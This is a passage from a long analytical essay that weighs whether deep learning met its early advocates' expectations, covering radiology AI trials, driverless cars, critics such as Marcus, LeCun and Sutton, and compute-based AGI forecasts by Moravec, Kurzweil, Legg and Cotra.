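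The best evidence comes from breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, AI first estimated the risk, then one radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the others, with the AI marking suspicious areas. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

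Finding more cancers is less useful if the extra ones would never have caused harm, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, the Lancet paper with the final results, gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. To pass, the AI procedure had to be no more than 20% worse. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the AI procedure passed narrowly, but the trial did not prove that it reduces interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

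The previous generation of software did much worse. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002, in which clinics that adopted computer-aided detection performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every image. A later trial with 31,301 women let AI clear low-risk mammograms on its own, so radiologists read only about a third of the total. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this procedure found 15% more cancers than having two radiologists read every mammogram. It also recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests, so part of the gain may have come from a lower threshold for recall.

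The results for AI working alone are weaker. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined nine studies and found that AI caught 73.3% of cancers and wrongly flagged 7.6% of women without cancer. The pairs of radiologists in MASAI's control group caught almost the same share of cancers but wrongly flagged only 1.5% of women without cancer. This suggests that AI alone raises about five times as many false alarms, though the comparison is rough because the studies covered different populations. Ciurescu and colleagues also found no sign that more recent studies reported higher accuracy. They recommend using AI as a second reader, not as a replacement for the radiologist.

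General-purpose AI models have improved much faster, from a lower starting point. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave 50 difficult cases to four radiologists, four trainees and five models. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Three months later, the team reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that Google's new model had scored 51%.

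A second version of the test has 200 cases and also measures whether a reader knows when to say "I don't know". A confident right answer earns ten points, a confident wrong one loses ten, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum is 2,000. A system that answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right would score 400 (1,200 − 800), while one that gives the same 120 right answers and declines the other 80 would score 1,200.

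The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that human experts scored 988.7 on this test, while the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Companies have released stronger models since, so the gap may already be smaller.

Whether Hinton's prediction about reading images came true depends on what "do better" means. Deep learning beat radiologists at particular tasks within five years, but after ten it has not been shown to beat them across the full range of scans they read.

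### Driverless cars

In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, told a TED audience that his eldest son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to preventing that. That December, Elon Musk told Fortune that Tesla would have complete autonomy in about two years. In August 2016 Ford promised a ride-hailing service by 2021 using cars with no steering wheel or pedals. In April 2019 Musk said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

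All these dates passed without the promised result. Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, in 2022. Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat to step in if necessary.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has come much closer. It opened a driverless ride service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In 2018 it had announced plans for up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for a million trips a day, within about two years. The 2026 figure works out to about 57,000 rides a day, less than 6% of that million.

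The cars that do run appear to be safe. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. But Waymo operates only in areas it has prepared in advance, and remote staff help the cars in confusing situations. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested help at unlit traffic lights that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked the road.

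These promises about driverless cars came from leaders of companies with cars or technology to sell, none of whom had been an early advocate of deep neural networks. Driverless cars also depend on sensors, maps and conventional software. The missed dates are good evidence that the industry expected too much from deep learning, but we can't infer much from them about what Hinton, LeCun or Bengio expected.

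### Why a capability can arrive without its expected effect

A job usually consists of many tasks. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in 2012, in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and patients, and teaching. If AI halved the time they spent on images, each radiologist would save 18% of the working day. But American radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. If their other work grew at the same rate, their total workload would be 1.25 × 0.82 = 1.025 times what it was before, so hospitals would need slightly more radiologists. One of Mousa's readers objects that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, so AI could save them more time.

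Demand for a task can also grow when it becomes cheaper or faster. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one in Vancouver found that its radiologists became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, partly because doctors ordered more scans when they could get results quickly. José Luis del Cura, a former president of the Spanish radiologists' society, says in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* that AI tools have also often increased demand for radiologists' reports.

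Rare cases matter more in real work than in most tests. Wachter describes a demonstration in which an AI system found a fracture in one bone of the forearm but missed another fracture an inch away, because its makers had not trained it on that bone. A radiologist has to look for both, and for any other visible disease. A tool that handles 95% of cases saves little labour if somebody has to examine every case to find the other 5%. A self-driving car likewise saves little labour if a person has to be ready to take over.

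Insurance also limits how far AI can replace radiologists. American public health insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, and many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, nevertheless believes that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him but argues that AI is not ready to replace them at scale.

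Automation has gone further where errors are less serious. Mousa reports that machines make 94% of content moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. Hinton expects the same shift in call centres, since people will not make many more calls just because answering them is cheaper.

Hospitals are also finding uses for AI that don't require replacing anyone. At 41 hospitals in Hungary, Czechia, Poland and Romania, AI checked 494,688 chest X-rays between January 2025 and August 2026. Radiologists reviewed the suspicious ones and ordered further tests in 4,288 cases. Those tests found 209 undiagnosed lung cancers, about one for every 20 cases. As Origo's *Rejtett tüdődaganatokat talált a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) points out, the study had no control group, so nobody knows how many of these cancers doctors would have found anyway.

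Gans thinks that because radiologists' jobs seemed so exposed to AI, their survival should make people more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. This relies heavily on one decade in which most of the tools could detect only one condition at a time. Mousa accepts that a sharp increase in AI's abilities could change the picture. Wachter suspects that hospitals will need fewer radiologists, or the same number for far more scans, but that this will take several decades. Better networks could solve the problem of rare cases but would not by themselves change insurance contracts or payment rules. An advocate who forecast only what networks could do was not wrong about those contracts and rules.

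### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the best-known technical critic of deep learning. His *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) lists ten concerns. He argued that deep learning needed huge amounts of data, transferred poorly to new situations, and had no natural way to represent hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a sentence. It struggled with open-ended inference, used little prior knowledge, and could not inherently tell causes from correlations. Its workings were opaque, it assumed a stable world, its answers could not be fully trusted, and it was hard to engineer with. Marcus wanted researchers to combine deep learning with symbolic AI rather than abandon it.

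Several of these concerns look much weaker now. Language models handle nested sentences and long computer programs fluently, and they answer questions whose answers are not stated in any text they receive. They also transfer what they have learned much more widely than the systems of 2018, most of which were trained for one task. The concerns about trust and opacity remain serious, as the radiology tests show. Several models would have scored much better on those tests if they had given no answer instead of a wrong one.

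In March 2022 Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus, opening with Hinton's remarks about radiologists. Researchers had found that language models improved steadily at predicting the next word as they grew larger. Marcus replied that this pattern might stop because it was only an observation, not a law of nature. He also argued that predicting words well is not the same as understanding them, and that reliable AI would need symbols as well as neural networks.

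The article's forecast that progress in deep learning was about to stall soon proved wrong. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and the mathematical results of 2026 are far beyond anything a language model could do when he wrote it. His argument for combining methods has held up better, since some of the most impressive mathematical systems also rely on the proof checker Lean.

Marcus also offered a more precise test in May 2022, when he challenged Musk to a $100,000 bet and listed five things he thought AI would not be able to do in 2029: follow a film, follow a novel, work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI has already made great progress on the last, as the Navier–Stokes proof showed, but still seems far from working as a competent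 cook. Musk did not take the bet, but the list is fairer than most standards that critics apply, because Marcus wrote it down beforehand.

### Learning from little data and from experience

Marcus's complaint about data is partly out of date. In 2020, OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* showed that GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its instructions, with no change to its weights. But it could do this only after training on hundreds of billions of words, and later models trained on more than ten trillion. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, so those later models trained on about 100,000 times as many.

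LeCun draws a different conclusion from a similar calculation. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or about 58 million seconds. If the two optic nerves together carry about 20 million bytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. A large language model of the time had trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, about a fiftieth as much. On this view, children learn from more and richer data than language models do, and text alone will never teach a machine how the physical world works. But much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and people born blind also learn how the world works.

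In January 2025 LeCun predicted that something better would replace the current kind of language model within three to five years. He left Meta at the end of that year to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. It works on "world models", networks that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next. World models are deep networks too, so LeCun still believes in deep learning, but he thinks the industry has put too much effort into text.

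Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that language models learn to imitate what people say and do not learn from what happens when they act. He said they have no real goals, so nothing counts as the right thing for them to say. He wants systems that keep learning from experience throughout their lives, as animals do. Companies now also train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them when their code runs or their proofs pass a check. That answers part of the objection, but the models still mostly stop learning before customers start using them.

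Sutton has experimental evidence that ordinary deep networks are bad at lifelong learning. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), he, Shibhansh Dohare and others trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs. The network got about 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, no better than a network without useful hidden layers. It had gradually lost the ability to learn. The team largely cured the problem with a modest change to backpropagation that continually resets a small number of little-used units to random values.

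### Reliability, physical skill and the brain

LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers because the risk of error builds up with every word. If each word has an independent 0.1% chance of taking the answer irreversibly off course, a 2,000-word answer has only about a 14% chance of staying on course. But errors are no longer irreversible, because newer models can notice a mistake, go back and try again. In mathematics, a proof checker helps them do this, whereas in medicine and most other work people have to find the errors themselves.

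People who rely on AI may also become worse at catching its mistakes. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who had got used to AI in colonoscopies and then worked without it. They found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the fall. But if the effect is real, human checks on an unreliable system become less useful the longer people rely on it.

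Progress in physical skill has lagged furthest behind deep learning's other achievements. LeCun often remarks that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and that no robot can clear a dinner table as well as a child. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot that needs a remote human operator for chores it has not learned. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a world model that LeCun helped to develop, learned from more than a million hours of video and just 62 hours of robot data. It then succeeded 65% to 80% of the time at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new surroundings. That is impressive for so little robot data, but a household robot would need to be more reliable.

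LeCun and Sutton judge language models by ambitions they have held for decades, so hostile critics did not invent these standards afterwards. The hope that neural networks would explain the brain is also an early one, and it was Hinton's reason for studying them. That hope has been partly met. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues at MIT showed that a deep network trained to recognise objects could predict about half of the variation in how cells in a monkey's visual cortex responded to pictures. But this similarity does not show that the network learned the way a brain does. In a 2022 paper on an alternative to backpropagation, Hinton wrote that backpropagation "remains implausible" as an account of how the cortex learns. By 2023 he had begun to suspect that backpropagation was a better way of learning than the brain's, which was one reason he moved up his estimate of when machines would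 become smarter than people.

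## The case that it went much as some people forecast

Some observers think deep learning's progress should not have surprised anyone, because a few people had published timelines that now look roughly right. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg all reasoned largely from the growth of computing power. They expected machines to reach roughly human ability between the 2020s and the middle of the century. Many AI researchers at the time thought it would take centuries.

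### From the retina to a date

The method is to estimate how much computation the human brain performs, extrapolate the falling price of computing, and find the year when a machine as powerful as a brain would become affordable.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions a second.

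Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, analysed positions about as fast as a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions a second. That is a thirtieth of his estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because Moravec had no independent way to measure that fraction.

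Moravec predicted that suitable machines would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Computers had doubled in power every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. In 1998, AI researchers' machines ran about 500 million instructions a second, and they needed to be 200,000 times faster, which would take between 17 and 18 doublings. That would take about 18 years at the fastest of the three rates (until 2016), 26 years at the middle rate (until 2024) and 35 years at the slowest (until 2033).

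He was right about the hardware. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, launched in January 2025 at $1,999 (about $1,000 in 1998 money), performs about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second. That price doesn't include the rest of the computer, and the card reaches that speed only when it does the same operation on many numbers at once, which is what neural networks require.

Even a hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by only 7 to 13 years, because it amounts to fewer than seven doublings. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his estimate rose from 10¹² operations a second in 1974 to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. The last increase barely changed his date, because the price of computing had meanwhile begun to fall faster.

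Some of his earlier forecasts gave much sooner dates, but they came with a condition. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could build a powerful enough computer in about ten years. Armstrong and Sotala, who have classified predictions about AI, call this kind of forecast a plan, meaning a prediction of what will happen if somebody decides to do something. Nobody made that effort, so the 1974 forecast can't be counted as right or wrong.

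Moravec expected human-level AI to come later than the hardware it needed. In 1998 he thought machines would match people's strongest skills "within another half century", and in *Rise of the Robots* he forecast a robot with human intelligence in 2040. Critics have sometimes merged his date for the hardware with his date for the AI. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) includes a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that this was uncharitable and probably rested on a misreading of Moravec's 1988 book. In the passage Christiano quoted, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to be powerful enough by 2030. Christiano took the surrounding text to mean that AI would transform the world between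 those two dates, with a wide margin of error.

### Kurzweil's dates

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting its connections, rather than by comparing it with the retina as Moravec had. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2019. He also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He still gave that date in *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast.

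Kurzweil's hardware forecast failed. Graphics cards that cost about $1,000 in 2019 performed around 1.3 × 10¹³ operations a second, less than a thousandth of the speed he forecast. His Turing test forecast looks much better. In 2025 researchers in San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, though Kurzweil has a bet on a harder version with two-hour interviews. If he wins, his date will have been right despite a large error in the calculation behind it. The error mattered less because language models mostly run in data centres, not on $1,000 computers.

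### Legg's forecast, from 2009 to 2026

Legg (2009), in his annual review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly human level would most likely arrive in 2025. The average of his probability distribution was 2028, and he gave a 90% chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He left this forecast unchanged at the end of 2011. He also expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020; it did so in 2022.

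Legg told Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models* that he formed his view in about 2001, after Kurzweil's book persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms that could use them would become more valuable, so researchers would look harder for such algorithms, and each success would attract more investment in computing and data. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a system on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI.

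He has kept to these dates since. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November he put the chance before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally estimating it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

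Legg's forecast has changed more than these numbers show. In 2011 he described his distribution as log-normal, with a longer tail on the late side. A log-normal curve that starts in 2010, peaks in 2025 and has a mean of 2028 gives a 50.4% chance of AGI before 2027 and 56.9% before 2028. Given only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026, the same curve would give it about a 13% chance (6.5 ÷ 49.6) of arriving in 2027. Legg's estimate is five times as high, so he has either become much more confident or adopted an easier target.

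The target may indeed be easier. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* defines minimal AGI as AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI also covers exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. If he meant full AGI in 2009, he now expects it in the early to mid-2030s, which is late in his original range.

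His forecast was also about what AI would be able to do, not how it would affect the world. According to AI Business' *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), he thought AGI might exist soon but that its widespread use was "decades away", because it would first have to become cheaper and robotics would have to mature.

### Why cheap computing came before the right methods

The AI writer Gwern Branwen argues that deep learning was easy to predict for anyone who believed that intelligence can come from networks of simple units, a view called connectionism, and that such networks would keep improving as they grew. He names Schmidhuber, Moravec and Sutskever among the few who believed this. Sutskever proposed in 2014 that a big enough network with enough data was bound to succeed. Branwen is surprised that an "extreme fringe lunatic theory" turned out to be correct.

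In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern asks why he and nearly everyone else ignored connectionism, and whether they were wrong or "just unlucky". His answer starts from a catch-22. With the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive results years earlier on existing supercomputers, and those results would have justified the expense. But finding those techniques took many failed experiments, which nobody would pay to run on a supercomputer. Progress had to wait until computing was so cheap that researchers with almost no funding could afford those experiments.

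Meanwhile, connectionism looked worse than its rivals. When computers are weak and data is scarce, a researcher can get better results by building in human knowledge. A method that learns everything from examples only does better later, and until then it attracts little money and few researchers. Its supporters could say that it would win once computers were powerful enough, but this sounded like wishful thinking to everyone else. Gwern usually trusts graphs of trends, but he cannot remember a graph of connectionism's performance that would have persuaded him.

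Moravec's history of computing supports the first part of this account. General computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but throughout that period the typical AI program ran on a machine that executed about a million instructions a second. Budgets had shrunk and the number of research groups had grown, so researchers bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. Moravec predicted that AI would have to wait for affordable machines, since nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what one person could do when people were readily available.

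The image network of 2012 fits this prediction well. Hinton's students trained it on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each when new. Together the cards performed about 3 × 10¹² operations a second. By Moravec's figures, the best supercomputers of 1998 were already that fast. So in principle someone could have trained a similar network 14 years earlier, given the right design, a large collection of labelled photographs and tens of millions of dollars.

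Gwern also argues that connectionism could not realistically have won in the 1970s, and that discovering backpropagation earlier would have made little difference. The historical record supports him on this, since Linnainmaa published the algorithm in 1970 and very little followed. But his account does not show that the boom had to wait until 2012. A government willing to fund failed experiments on supercomputers in the 1990s might have started it several years sooner.

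Moravec did not foresee how the economics would change after 2012. Companies now train their best models in data centres that cost billions of dollars, not on cheap machines. He expected supercomputers to be too busy with urgent problems in physics and mathematics to run AI, but in 2026 OpenAI spent several million dollars running AI to solve one such problem, the Navier–Stokes question.

### Forecasting hardware and forecasting deep learning

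Someone can predict when computers will match the brain's computing power without knowing how anyone will program them. Yudkowsky draws an analogy with energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks computing power is a similarly poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because an artificial mind could use it far more or less efficiently than a brain does.

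Carl Shulman, who researches AI forecasting, replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that computing power deserves the most attention because it has changed the most, growing by many powers of ten while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few powers of ten. Old software also cannot make much use of new hardware, and researchers often invent better methods because more powerful machines have made them worthwhile.

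Christiano described experiments on chess programs in which the relative importance of hardware and software depends on the goal. With modern software, a player could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. With the old software and modern hardware, the same win would have cost less than a thousandth as much. On that measure, hardware had improved far more than software. But software matters much more if the goal is to play as well as a 2015 program, because the old programs gain too little from extra computing power to catch up. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point by asking whether any amount of computing power would let a chatbot in the style of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3.

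These examples suggest that hardware helps to predict when something will become possible, but not which method will make it possible. In his article, Moravec expected learning to replace hand-written rules as computers grew more powerful. He also predicted that large computers "at the factory" would process huge training sets and that companies would then copy the results to many smaller machines, much as they do with AI models today. But his main example of learning was a speech recogniser built on statistical tables, and he did not single out neural networks as the method that would succeed.

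Legg came closer in a 2009 post, where he wrote that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He guessed that within ten years one of several approaches would produce a learning system able to play the part of the brain's cortex in an AGI. The first approach on his list was deep belief networks, the kind of network behind the 2006 revival of deep learning, and he had read that graphics cards could train them about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. He also expected AGI to need reinforcement learning. This counts as a forecast of deep learning, but a hedged one, since the other approaches he listed have mattered much less. The argument about data that he gave Patel is even more impressive, but he made it in 2023 and it does not appear in the 2009 post.

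GPT-3 offers a rough test of whether brain-sized computation is enough. OpenAI used about 10²³ operations to train it in 2020. By Moravec's estimate, a human brain would take 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to do that much computation, which is roughly an adult's whole life so far. GPT-3 was still well short of human ability. This shows that matching his figure for the brain was not enough for human-level AI, though it doesn't refute Moravec, who expected AI to lag behind hardware.

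### Luck and the rest of the record

When enough people forecast an event, some will be right by chance. Suppose 100 people each pick a year of this century at random, and a guess within two years of the event counts as a success. Each has about a 5% chance, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Finding one accurate forecaster afterwards therefore proves little. A better test is whether the same person's other predictions were also accurate.

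Moravec's other forecasts had mixed results. In 1999 he expected small robot vacuum cleaners to become an early consumer product, and they did within a few years. He also expected that by 2010 person-sized robots, with minds something like a lizard's, would dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He thought this would need five billion instructions a second. Ordinary computers could manage that well before 2010, but household robots still struggle with such chores.

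He also compared advancing computers to water gradually flooding a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. AI did master mathematical proofs before housework, as this picture implies. But the picture also implies that AI would do research mathematics before it became good at conversation, and the opposite happened with chatbots.

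Moravec said what would count against his forecast. If greater computing power did not eventually produce human-level abilities, he wrote, robots would still lack particular skills even when their computers matched the whole brain. Physical dexterity is now the obvious candidate, although affordable computers matched his figure for the brain only about two years ago.

Kurzweil made far more predictions, and many of them were bolder. In 1999 he predicted that people would dictate most text by 2009, but that year they still mostly typed. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that the 21st century will bring 20,000 years of progress, and describes his vision of a future without poverty or disease. He also expects the Singularity, in which machines transform human life beyond recognition, to come in 2045.

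Aaronson found such dates "so absurdly precise" that he doubted any sound method could have produced them. Norvig admits that Kurzweil's forecasting record is better than his own, though this compares Kurzweil with only one other person. Both can be right, because Aaronson was judging the reasoning and Norvig the results. A forecaster who expects rapid change will do well in a period of rapid change even if the reasoning is poor. Aaronson's complaint applies less to Legg, who gave an 18-year range as well as a most likely date.

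Legg's most specific secondary prediction, made at the end of 2011, was that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, almost all of it learned. The nearest candidate, DeepMind's Gato, appeared in 2022, more than two years late. It could describe pictures, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, but it did not process sound.

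In 2022, Gwern made a list of predictions in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, and he later added notes on how they had turned out. He was right that AI-generated video would advance quickly, and he suggested that automated theorem proving might be about to take off. He says his most important mistake was thinking that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT appeared later that year, and its success pushed its competitors to provide that access.

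The successful forecasts are also not independent. Legg took his main premises from Kurzweil, and Kurzweil and Moravec both relied on the same long fall in the price of computing. Their similar dates are therefore much weaker evidence than three dates reached separately. Legg also helped make his own forecast come true. He told Patel that DeepMind had probably sped AI up a little, though he thought most of the progress would have happened soon anyway.

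### The same method with better data

A fair assessment of these forecasters' method should include people who used it and got a different answer. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough forecast of this kind. She considered both the brain's computing power and how much computation it might take to train a system of human ability. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her median was more than 20 years later than Legg's, though she had 11 more years of evidence.

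Scott Alexander reviewed her forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thinks she was right that progress would come from scaling up networks, and nearly right about how much companies would spend. Her main error was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The research organisation Epoch puts the figure at about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, she forecast that effective computing power, which combines hardware and algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

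Small differences in growth rates have large effects over time. If AGI needs 10¹² times the effective computing power of 2020, reaching that level would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but only 12 at 10.7-fold. Alexander reports that using Epoch's figures in a later version of the model changes its date from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander concludes that the approach was sound and one input was badly wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part is estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong too. Alexander thinks this estimate matters less, because her highest and lowest figures roughly cancel out. But his evidence that the corrected model works is that its date for AGI, 2030, matches what people in the field now expect. This agreement between forecasts would show little if those people were wrong.

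## Which expectations to measure against, and how to score them

People who disagree about whether deep learning has met expectations are often comparing it with different expectations. If AI gains some ability in 2025, it is 20 years early for a specialist who expected it in 2045, on time for a founder who predicted "the mid-2020s", and six years late for an investor who heard a company promise it by 2019. All three could agree on every fact about the technology. Those who say deep learning exceeded expectations rely mostly on what informed outsiders expected. Those who say it fell short rely mostly on company deadlines and Hinton's radiology forecast, and those who say it went as forecast rely mostly on a few people who extrapolated computing power.

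### Five yardsticks

The founders' dated statements are the most direct evidence of what deep learning's early advocates expected, but there are few of them. People also tend to remember the boldest predictions, and often repeat famous ones without their context. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives two examples. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of symbolic AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied saying it.

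The expectations of typical specialists, usually measured by survey, show how far progress surprised the field as a whole. Typical specialists can be much more cautious than famous ones. In 1972, 42% of 67 British and American computer scientists thought adult human-level intelligence was more than 50 years away. But most specialists have no training in forecasting, and a survey of AI researchers in 2010 would mostly have reached people who did not work on neural networks, so it would have measured the opinion that the early advocates were arguing against. Specialists also rarely write down forecasts unless asked, and what they later remember expecting is less reliable than a written record. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began registering personal forecasts in advance after underestimating a year of progress, as *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) explains.

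Trained forecasters practise putting probabilities on future events and are scored on their accuracy. Forecasts by the best of them, known as superforecasters, show what a careful outsider could have predicted from public information. But superforecasters mostly practise on the near future. Muehlhauser (2019) notes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that made superforecasters famous, covered only the next one to six months. They also came to AI late. The tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* took place in 2022, so it cannot show what anyone expected when the deep learning boom began.

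Critics' forecasts show whether deep learning has passed the limits its opponents set, but they are a low bar. If a critic rules out an ability this century and an advocate expects it by 2020, its arrival in 2030 refutes the critic but is still ten years later than the advocate expected. A critic may also have been attacking a different technique. Muehlhauser considers the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus the most substantive early critic of AI, but Dreyfus's main target was symbolic AI, so the later success of neural networks does little to refute him.

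Investors reveal something about their expectations by how much money they commit, but they may sensibly back a company they expect to fail. If a company has a 10% chance of returning 30 times the money and otherwise returns nothing, the average return is three times the stake. *Reflexive expectations in innovation financing* presents the sociologist Jens Beckert's view that investors rely on stories about the future because they cannot calculate the odds.

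The public's expectations are even harder to define, because films shaped many of them. KDnuggets' *Is Deep Learning Overhyped?* quotes Bengio saying, around the start of 2016, that he had seen people exaggerate how close deep learning was to human-level intelligence, often by relying on images from films and science fiction. So at least one founder was telling the public to expect less as the boom grew.

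The question is what early advocates expected, so the main standard has to be their own dated statements. Surveys and forecasting tournaments are better evidence of how much deep learning surprised informed people in general, because they cover more people and often record probabilities. Critics' forecasts and company promises are mainly useful for judging the critics and companies themselves.

### What promises are for

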